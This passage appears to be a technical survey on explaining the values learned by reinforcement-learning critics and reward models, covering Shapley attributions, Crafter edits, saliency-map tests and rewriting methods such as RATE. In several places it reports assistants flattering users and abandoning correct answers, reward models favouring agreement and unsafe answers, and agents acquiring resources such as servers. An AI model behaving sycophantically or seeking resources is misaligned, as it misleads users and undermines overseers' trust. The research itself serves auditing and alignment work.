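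Even a good explanation of one choice can miss a pattern. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10 percent of requests. The habit needs explaining, even though no single choice of the song does. They define a behavior as any number computed from the whole policy, such as how often an agent rents extra servers, and propose adapting the performance game from 2023 to divide that number. This would suit an observer worried about a general tendency to acquire resources, but Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented it.

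### The cost of exact shares

Each value in these games is an average over the agent's possible states, so with n features the number of terms in one exact explanation grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, or roughly 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues treat this as about the limit of exact computation. The outcome game is even harder to compute, because every combination of a state and a set of features defines a slightly different agent, whose return must be estimated.

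*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the sums with two neural networks. The first takes a state with some features blanked out and learns to predict the agent's output for the full state. Many states look the same once they are partly blank, so its best prediction is the average output of the states that match, which is the conditional value.

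The second network takes a state and outputs a share for every feature at once. Training adjusts the shares so that the shares of the features in any set C add up as closely as possible to the value of C minus the value when no features are known. With the right weight on each set, the best fit gives the Shapley values. A final step spreads any remainder equally among the features so that the total is exact.

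With this method, called FastSVERL, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both networks and for the estimated returns on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. That means a typical error of up to 0.1, which would be noticeable next to shares of 0.25 like those in the behavior game at the road junction.

On larger versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the last of which has at least 280 billion states, the first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates to converge and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million, with no clear upward trend as the number of features grew. Nobody can compute exact shares for games of this size, so these results show that training converges but can't confirm that the shares are right. Because the second network learns from the first, it will reproduce the first network's mistakes.

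A variant drops the first network. At each training step, it uses the agent's output in one randomly chosen state that matches the visible features, and the noise averages out over many steps. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. It requires a way to find matching states, which is easy with 53 states and much harder with billions.

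Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the errors rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 they stayed fairly low. Anyone who wants to watch a critic's values form during training would need these extra updates.

General-purpose estimators are also improving. A part's Shapley value depends only on the differences between the value of each set of parts and the value of all the remaining parts together. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) saves effort by fitting only these differences. For the plan with three concepts, that means learning four differences instead of eight scores.

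A network trained to imitate an agent on partly blank inputs may also differ from the agent. In *EXPOSURE*, Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a single network that both chooses actions and handles blank inputs. Their agent takes the action with the highest score, so the scores they divide among the features are the ones that determine its behavior. They also divide the uncertainty of the return, because two actions with the same average score can carry very different risks.

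They tested the shares on tic-tac-toe and 4 × 4 Minesweeper, where exact values are available. The table shows the average rank correlation between the estimated and exact shares of the score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method put the squares in the right order.

| Game | Separate imitating network | One network for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.63 | 0.67 |
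| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent that sometimes errs | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Minesweeper | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The single network does better in all three cases, though only slightly in the first. It has about four times as many parameters as one of the rival agents, but Farhadyar and colleagues found that enlarging that rival didn't eliminate the difference. But a correlation of 0.67 on a nine-square board still leaves much disagreement about which squares matter most, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the sizes of the shares are right.

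## Crafter and the diamond that needs a pickaxe

An observer can avoid scoring partly blank states by editing the game, for instance by turning a diamond into ordinary stone. Naderi and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a critic that had learned to play Crafter. A diamond in Crafter is worth something only to a player with an iron pickaxe, so researchers can use the game to test whether a learned critic contains anything like the 6TS term in the agent's plan.

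### A game with 22 points

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The player looks for food and water, fights zombies, collects materials and builds tools in a new world each episode. Each of the 22 achievements is worth 1 point, but only the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. The player also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. Many achievements depend on others. For example, collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, and collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

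Naderi and colleagues used PPO, which was also used to train the CoinRun agent, to train an agent on the fast reimplementation of Crafter described in *Craftax* (2024). They trained it for 100 billion steps but studied the version saved after 10 billion, when the gains from further training had begun to shrink. That version unlocked nearly every achievement in a typical episode, but collected a diamond in only 35 percent of 10,000 test episodes.

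The agent received 1,345 numbers at each step instead of an image. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that 1,323 describe the 63 tiles around the player, 12 describe the inventory, and 4 give health, food, drink and energy. The other 6 give the player's direction, the light level and whether the player is asleep. An observer can therefore remove a pickaxe from the input by changing one number. Because the concepts are inputs, researchers don't have to search a hidden layer for them, as they did in CoinRun.

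### Ranking the edited states

Naderi and colleagues edited states from the test episodes and used the rules of the game to work out which version should score highest. They then counted how often the critic gave that version the highest score.

For the diamond, they used the state just before the agent first collected one, when it faced the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. They scored four versions of each state, with the pickaxe kept or removed and with the diamonds left alone or replaced by stone. They dropped 21 states in which the agent had enough material to make another pickaxe. The test for iron and the stone pickaxe worked the same way.

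| Edited items | Expected result | States | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Both together beat the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Both together beat the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Plant | Ripe beats unripe | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Visible water, drink level, health | Water adds most when drink and health are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
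| Visible cows, food level, health | Cows add most when food and health are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

Random scores would put the diamond and pickaxe first in only 25 percent of states, so the critic has learned something about them. The success rates also rose during training as the agent got better at collecting the relevant item.

### Does the diamond test show an interaction?

Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic that had merely learned to associate diamonds with reward would raise its score for any visible diamond, whether or not the agent could collect it. They take the 95.61 percent as strong evidence against this. But the test can't rule out such a critic, as three invented examples show. The last column is the interaction of the diamond and the pickaxe.

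| Critic | Both | Diamond only | Pickaxe only | Neither | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values the diamond only with a pickaxe | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Adds separate values for each | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats each as a substitute for the other | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |

All three would pass the test in every state. The second is the critic that Naderi and colleagues wanted to exclude, since it adds a full point for any diamond. The ranking shows that the pickaxe raises the score when there is a diamond, and the diamond raises it when there is a pickaxe. To find an interaction, an observer also has to know what each does without the other.

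The size of the interaction is also unknown. Naderi and colleagues report that the success rate stays the same if the winning version has to lead by more than 0.00001, but that margin is a tiny fraction of the 1 point a diamond earns. An interaction of 0.9 would mean that the critic assigns value to diamonds almost only when the agent can collect them, while 0.05 would mean that it assigns value to nearly any diamond. The paper does report a size for the plant, with a ripe one scoring 0.652 higher on average than an unripe one. This is less than the full point for eating it, perhaps because an unripe plant may ripen later.

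The water test is better evidence of an interaction. Naderi and colleagues measured how much the critic's score dropped when they replaced all visible water with grass, and repeated this with health at 2 or 9 and drink at 0 or 9. A critic that added separate values would show the same drop every time and would never pass the test. With health at 2, the real critic valued visible water more when drink was at 0 than at 9 in 98.47 percent of states. This comparison checks the sign of the interaction formula, so visible water and a low drink level interact in this critic. The result for health is weaker. For a thirsty agent, water added more at low health than at full health in 85.63 percent of states.

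### Why tools lower the score

The critic's score starts high in each episode and falls to nearly zero as the agent collects achievements. The agent has no memory and can't see which achievements it has unlocked, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was estimating progress from the inventory. To test this, they paired a state from a fifth of the way through each episode with one from four fifths of the way through, and swapped the inventories. In 89.1 percent of the 10,000 pairs, the later inventory gave a lower score in both states.

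Attributing the score to its parts would therefore often give tools and materials a negative contribution. This would not mean that the agent dislikes them, because training never penalized owning a tool and gave a point for making one.

Suppose the agent is about to make an iron pickaxe and will then find a diamond one time in three. Without discounting, the state before it makes the pickaxe is worth 1 + 1/3, and the state afterward is worth 1/3. The prediction error is 1 + 1/3 − 4/3 = 0, so the critic is correct. If the observer now deletes the pickaxe, the critic's input no longer shows that the agent has already earned the point for making it, so the score goes back up to 4/3 and the pickaxe gets a contribution of −1.

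However, making the pickaxe is worth 4/3 to this agent and never making one is worth nothing, so it will make one whenever it can. The attribution describes *having* a pickaxe, but the agent's choice depends on *getting* one. Confusing the two could also mislead someone checking whether an AI agent is inclined to acquire servers. If training rewarded the agent only for acquiring them, its critic could give servers a negative contribution even though the agent acquired them at every opportunity.

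More generally, a value estimate combines what an agent wants with what it believes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this explicit in a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Suppose being early in the game is worth 10 and being late in it is worth 0.5, whatever the agent is carrying. If an agent with a full inventory has a 90 percent chance of being late in the game, the desirability of "I have a full inventory" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45. If an agent with an empty inventory has a 10 percent chance of being late, the desirability of "I have an empty inventory" is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.05. The full inventory scores 7.6 points lower only because it makes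 a late stage of the game more likely.

The inventory's effect also provides some of the evidence for an interaction that is missing from the diamond test. Next to a diamond, the iron pickaxe nearly always raises the score. If it lowers the score elsewhere, as the swaps suggest, then its effect changes direction, and no change of scale could remove the interaction. This is still an inference, because the swaps changed the whole inventory and not just the pickaxe. For stone, the inventory effect is larger than the gain from being able to collect it. Stone can be collected only with a wood pickaxe, but it is so common that the critic typically scores it lower with the pickaxe than without.

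### A forecast of the agent's own habits

The test agent ended 69 percent of its episodes by walking into lava. Hafner included no penalty for death because losing health already reduces reward, but lava kills the player at once without that reduction. An agent with few points left to earn has a reason to walk into it. Losing a health point subtracts 0.1 now, and regaining it later adds slightly less than 0.1 after discounting, so staying alive can have a negative expected reward. The critic's score was negative in 72 percent of the states just before the agent entered lava.

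But many of these agents still had something left to earn, since 64 percent of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. The low scores from the first agent's critic may still have been accurate, because a critic predicts the reward that its own agent will collect, and this agent tended to walk into lava. A low score can therefore result from the agent's habits as well as from the state of the world.

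### Could the edited states occur in play?

Scores for off-distribution states are unreliable, but most of the edits in Crafter seem safe because they produce states that can occur in play. A player can find a diamond before making an iron pickaxe, or face ordinary stone while carrying an iron pickaxe. The agent also has no memory for an edited state to contradict.

The inventory swap is less safe because it can put an agent with no pickaxe in a tunnel that only a pickaxe could have dug, which never happens in play. Giving a late inventory to an agent in an early state causes less trouble, since an agent with good tools can always walk back to the grassland.

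Researchers on counterfactual explanations often set a stricter requirement, that the agent could get from the original state to the edited one. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that two states with nearly identical features may be very far apart in play, and *RACCER* (2023) measures the distance by the number of actions between them. Removing a pickaxe fails this requirement because players keep their tools. The requirement would matter for advising a player on what to do next, but to find out what a critic values, it is enough that some episode could have led to the edited state.

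Even a possible edit may change more than intended. Replacing a diamond with stone also gives the agent something else to mine, as Naderi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call such edits "fat-hand" because they accidentally change another relevant part of the game.

### Testing what saliency maps suggest

Atrey and colleagues asked whether *saliency maps* could be trusted. These are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, and many are a form of ablation on pixels. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on such maps. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental evidence.

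They then tested three hypotheses of their own by editing the state of Atari games:

- In Breakout, the map often highlights a gap that the ball has made in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for such tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't simply move with the tunnel. It got weaker in one direction and stronger in the other.
- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent collected different amounts of reward, but the score remained about as salient as before.
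- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed more salient. Measurements showed no meaningful relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference.

The Breakout result shows that the map was poor evidence for the claim. It doesn't prove that the agent ignores tunnels, because the test measured the map and not where the agent aimed.

More recent work on Pong gives a clearer case of a misleading map. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues describe agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, and they played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. The researchers also made simplified versions of 15 Atari games. People improved on 13 of them,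 while the agents' scores fell sharply on most.

For its inventory finding, the Crafter study followed the method that Atrey and colleagues recommend. The researchers formed a hypothesis from a plot of the critic's score over an episode, then tested it by intervening on the game. Their other tests started from the game's rules, so they could detect only knowledge that the researchers already had in mind.

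### Recovering beliefs from many goals

Naderi and colleagues conclude that their critic contains an implicit world model. The critic has evidently learned several rules of the game, but a value estimate for a single goal usually fits many beliefs. Suppose an action could lead to state X, Y or Z, worth 1, 0 and 0.5 to the agent. If the action's value is 0.5, the agent may be sure of reaching Z, or it may expect either X or Y with equal probability.

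A second goal can settle whether the agent expects Z. If only Z is worth anything under that goal, say 1 point, the action will score 1 if the agent expects Z and 0 if it expects X or Y. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) proved a general version of this. When the outcomes of actions are uncertain and there are finitely many states, accurate action values determine the world model if the agent has at least as many goals as there are states and the rewards are suitably varied. When the outcome of every action is certain, one goal is almost always enough.

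Fewer goals can work in practice. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach four positions, then searched for the world model that best fitted its action values. Although those values were rough, the recovered model was very accurate. A policy trained entirely inside it did nearly as well as possible on goals the arm had never practiced, such as reaching a particular joint velocity.

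The method assumes that the observer already knows the rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar relationship, in which an agent's policy and goals together reveal its world model, and its policy and world model together can reveal its goals. The theorems of Letcher and colleagues also require the agent to see the whole state and have a value for each action. They don't apply to the Crafter critic, which has one set of rewards, sees only nearby tiles and scores states rather than actions.

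An observer can also learn little about an agent's goals from its recovered world model. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to drive a car in a hilly valley, one to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics, so an observer with only the models could hardly have told which agent had the speed goals.

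## Reward models and removing one attribute from a text

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers to supply the reward for further training. It is hard to divide its scores among the attributes of an answer, because an attribute such as tone or agreement with the reader can't be removed by changing one number, as an observer can remove a pickaxe in Crafter.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. Training adjusts the scores r so that this formula predicts the labels:

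P(person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the predictions. The labels also don't record people's reasons, so when someone picks an answer that is longer, friendlier and more accurate, we can't tell from the label which of these mattered.

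A reward model scores finished answers and doesn't forecast later rewards, so it isn't quite a critic. Its score also isn't the valence that the language model gives to a thought. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if agreeing with the user raises it, training can produce a model that flatters users.

### What people's choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied this possibility in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). All five AI assistants they tested showed sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. For example, the assistants gave up correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?"

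To see whether people's judgments encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset, and GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the feature's weight. A single feature changed the probability by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

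The agreement feature combines two labels, one for views the user states and one for views the user only implies. Their estimated weights had the strongest correlation of any pair (−0.3), so the data determined the sum of the weights better than the split between them. The coin and the wall in CoinRun posed the same problem.

The weighted sum predicted 71.3 percent of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (roughly 72 percent). This is only weak evidence that people's preferences are additive, because choices are noisy, which limits how well any formula can predict them, and an interaction that matters in a few conversations would hardly change overall accuracy.

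### Agreeing with a user who is right

Agreement probably interacts with correctness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human preferences therefore don't uniformly favor flattery.

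It is hard to measure the value of agreement by editing an answer, because an answer that stops agreeing also makes a different claim. But an observer can leave the answers alone and change what the user says. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the question of which country grew the most rice in 2020, where the correct answer is China:

| User's stated opinion | Score of "China" | Score of "India" | Difference |
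| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| India | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so the last column is the one to use. When the user states no opinion, the correct answer scores 2.5 higher than the wrong one. When the user says China, the correct answer also agrees with the user, and the difference grows by 1.5. When the user says India, the wrong answer agrees, and the difference shrinks by 0.5. If correctness always adds 2.5, agreement adds 1.5 when the user is right and 0.5 when the user is wrong.

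Without the last row, an observer might assume that agreement always adds the same amount, and would calculate 3 for correctness and 1 for agreement. These values fit the first two rows perfectly but do not account for the interaction.

### Attributes nobody listed in advance

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features beforehand. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a sparse autoencoder to find features in seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference between the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The autoencoder learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where the feature had a high value. A regression estimated how much each feature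 changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

On average, these features achieved 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. They also revealed preferences that few people would have thought to list:

- In data from the public comparison site LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The winning answers were often unsafe.
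- In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered it by 34 points, although 75 percent of the raters described themselves as center or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was simply irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to dislike it, and then mark down answers to questions where it matters.

Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn these features even though they may not cause people's choices. They tested one feature by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which a refusal had lost. A reward model trained on the changed data chose the safe answer in 46.2 percent of test cases, compared with 8.9 percent for one trained on the original labels and 25 percent for random guessing.

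Sparse autoencoders can also show what a reward model itself computes. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features inside a trained reward model, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the model. Reward models typically end with a weighted sum, so the software library *reward-lens* (2026) can calculate each feature's contribution directly:

contribution of feature i = fᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

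Here fᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is its direction among the network's activations, and w is the vector of weights in the final sum. Each contribution is Byrnes's weight times activation, and the contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant and a small part that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

As with Byrnes's critic, a plain sum in the last layer can hide an interaction that arises earlier. If the network rewards agreement only when the user is right, the last layer may have a feature for "agrees with a correct claim".

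Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A simple linear edit inside the network reduced some biases but not others.

### Rewriting an answer, then rewriting it again

The most obvious way to measure how an attribute affects a reward model's score is to compare the average scores of answers with and without it. But if the gloomy movie reviews in a collection also contain more typos, this comparison will count the effect of the typos as an effect of gloominess.

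A better way is to have a language model rewrite each answer to change only the attribute, and score both versions. But the model usually makes other changes too, such as fixing grammar, tidying the layout and smoothing the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by having the model rewrite its rewrite to restore the attribute, then comparing the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original's score.

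One test used an attribute that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. Some words were scrambled, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6.

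| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent value of starting with a vowel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original and rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) | −2.0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite and rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) | 0 |

Suppose the attribute adds a to the reward and the rewriter's other changes add e. Comparing the original with a single rewrite gives a − e for an answer that has the attribute and a + e for one that lacks it. These errors cancel if both groups are the same size and benefit equally from rewriting, but not if only one group has typos to fix. With two rewrites, e appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels.

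The method also changes the estimated effect of length. One answer in the data listed the "Pros for ssd's" in a single untidy line and scored 0.134. GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, and the new version scored 0.174. GPT-4o then shortened that version, which brought the score to 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 when the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.010 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite.

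### Length, sentiment and helpfulness

Reber and colleagues used three experiments to check the method where they knew roughly what to expect.

In the vowel experiment, the share of scrambled words was raised in steps. As it rose, the plain comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

The test for length used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since its score should depend on how positive a review is, not how long. The reviews were selected so that the share of positive ones that were long rose from 50 to 100 percent. Over that range, the effect of length estimated by plain comparison changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

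They expected helpfulness to have a real positive effect. As they made helpful answers in the test data more likely to be complex, the plain estimate of the value of helpfulness grew. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, though the double rewrite's changed less.

They then tested several leading reward models. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. From this they suggest that the well-known bias toward long answers may be mostly an artifact of plain comparisons. One model, designed partly to remove this bias from an earlier model, had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalize complexity.

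Plain comparisons seem to exaggerate the length bias, but it is probably real. Fein and colleagues still found one in 2026, and other researchers have found that padding an answer can raise its score.

RATE also estimates an attribute's effect on the score separately for answers that have it and answers that don't. For helpfulness, the two estimates could differ substantially. They would be equal if helpfulness added a fixed amount to every score. Unless the rewriting itself caused it, a gap would mean that the effect of helpfulness depends on what else is in the answer or the prompt.

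### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right average under two assumptions.

One assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This would fail if GPT-4o added new facts whenever it lengthened an answer and kept them whenever it shortened one. It can also fail when the attribute doesn't fit the text. GPT-4o's rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

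The other is that the unintended changes don't interact with the attribute. Suppose a reward model scores answers by

score = A + 2W + 2AW

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and W is 1 if it is well written. For a clumsy answer, agreement is worth 1. If the rewriter turns everything into good prose, RATE compares a polished answer that agrees, which scores 5, with a polished one that doesn't, which scores 2. It reports 3. This is the correct value of agreement in well-written answers, but not in the answers the observer started with. The value of servers likewise depended on whether the agent had a task.

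There is no ground truth for whether a rewrite changed only the intended attribute, so Reber and colleagues judged this by reading the rewrites. They also say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained on its scores.

Later researchers have dealt with imperfect rewrites in other ways. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one important attribute. Since the rewrites may change superficial features too, it adds pairs in which both answers are irrelevant to the question and labels them as ties. These ties teach the model not to reward, for example, bullet points in an off-topic answer. *VoirDire* (2026), on language models that act as judges, calculates a limit on how much faulty rewrites can distort the result.

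In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer outscored another. They tested each reason by adding the behavior it described to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model where this worked best, adding the behavior raised the score 65 percent of the time, removing it lowered the score 59 percent of the time, and both tests succeeded only 48 percent of the time.

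These tests compare a rewrite with an original, so any general polish the rewriter adds can distort the results. Polish makes the adding test easier to pass and the removing test harder. Requiring a behavior to pass both tests avoids crediting it for the polish, but also rejects real effects that are smaller than the polish's. Some failures may therefore come from this polish. Others may come from interactions between the behavior and the rest of the answer. For example, adding a friendly opening could improve a blunt answer, while removing one from an answer that is warm throughout might do no harm.

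He and colleagues also used the proposed reasons to find suspicious preferences, such as for padding, prestigious wording and restating what the user said. They then retrained three reward models to resist these preferences. Average accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70 to 79 percent for one model and from 77 to 78 percent for another. On the sycophancy questions, however, the first model gained only 1 point and the second lost 2.

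### The network has never seen a text with a hole in it

Rewriting produces natural text but changes too much. Deleting words changes exactly what the observer intends, but the resulting text is unlike the network's training data, so the drop in the score combines the words' contribution with the network's response to an unusual input.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for "great", an observer replaces the word with the mask token, a symbol for a missing word, and measures how much the output drops. But the mask never appeared in this training, so the network's output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons. Two networks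 that had learned the same thing about "great" could therefore get different explanations.

They disagree with the common claim that nobody can tell whether the drop comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. They argue that the cause is not ambiguous for one trained network, because replacing the word caused the drop. The problem is that people expect the explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, and it partly reflects accidents. I think both descriptions imply that an observer who wants to know what a reward model values should not trust a score that training never shaped.

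One study compared ways of removing words from a text. It trained networks from ten random starting points on two tasks, judging the sentiment of movie reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming that a smaller drop meant a less strange input.

| How the words were removed | Result |
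| --- | --- |
| Stop the network from attending to them | Among the two best |
| Replace them with the mask token | Among the two best |
| Cut them out and close the gap | Up to 4.7 points worse than the best |
| Set their embeddings to zero | Up to 10.5 points worse than the best |
| Average over likely substitutes from another model | Often more than 10 points worse than the best |

The last result is surprising, since likely substitutes should look natural. But a plausible new word can change the meaning of a sentence, just as a rewriter can.

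### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

The same difficulty arises when researchers remove a concept inside a network. Suppose a part of a reward model outputs 8 for answers that agree with the user and 6 for answers that don't. Setting the output to 0 doesn't mean "no information about agreement", because the part never outputs 0. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, zero is an arbitrary value for the network.

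The average, 7, may not be neutral either. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares it to averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible", which doesn't produce "mediocre". Resampling takes the value from another text, which gives a normal value of 6 or 8, but this may contradict what the rest of the network has detected.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the insertion of misleading information *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage to the network's predictions on average. Any other replacement that ignores the input removes no more information than this constant does, so any extra damage it does must come from spoofing.

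They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero, 33 percent as much as the average, and 18 percent as much as a borrowed value. Most of the importance the usual methods assigned to a typical component was therefore spoofing.

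Even the best constant can leave some spoofing, because every possible value may give the network some information. The method also measures the size of the change in the output but not its direction, so an observer who wants a signed contribution to a score would have to adapt it.

Small choices about how to replace a feature's value can change the results greatly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked the features of GPT-2 by the effect of resampling them. A measure of how much the 50 top-ranked features had in common was 4 percent under the usual method, which let any feature receive a resampled value and so switched on features that the text didn't contain. The measure rose to 83 percent when inactive features stayed at zero.

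### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train the network on texts with missing words, so that such inputs are familiar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every example to the training data, with the same label but only 5 to 50 percent of the words. This reduced the loss of accuracy from removing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

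Retraining also changed the explanations. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered an ordinary network's confidence by 56 points and the retrained network's by only 32. Some of the ordinary network's drop was probably a response to the damaged text.

But retraining produces a different network. The method would teach a reward model to guess people's preferences from fragments, and the model might come to reward different features of complete answers. It suits developers who plan for it from the start better than an observer who wants to understand an existing model. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random starting weights.

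Another remedy is to give both sides of a comparison the same disturbance, as RATE does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in an image network with a meaningless change of the same size and counts only the difference as the effect of the content. But if the shared disturbance is too large, it can hide the effect. On images larger than those in training, the difference was 0.23 percentage points when the researchers recalculated the averages for that image size, but about zero when they reused the old averages, because the mismatch disturbed both sides so much.

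Replacing some of a network's activations with values from another text can produce a combination that never normally occurs, even if each value is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations normally stay within a circle of radius 1, and one text produces (1, 0) while another produces (0, 1). Combining the first number from the first text with the second number from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle.

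The unusual combination is sometimes harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. In other cases, it activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. The output can still match the observer's prediction, but that match is then misleading evidence about how the network normally works.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training objective that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. This preserved the intervention's accuracy in a language model with 7 billion parameters, but they don't consider it a final solution. An altered state can look natural and still differ from the original in more than the intended concept, so the observer must still check what else has changed.

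## Keys, chests, and valuing a means for its own sake

An observer can measure how much one part adds to a score by editing a game or rewriting an answer, but these edits don't show why. For example, the 6 points that servers add to the agent's plan could reflect terminal or instrumental value. Researchers have studied this ambiguity in a maze where keys are useful only for opening chests.

### Agents that collect too many keys

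Matthew Barnett suggested the maze in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it for the same project in which they moved the coin in CoinRun. When the agent touches a key, the key goes into its inventory. When the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest brings a reward.

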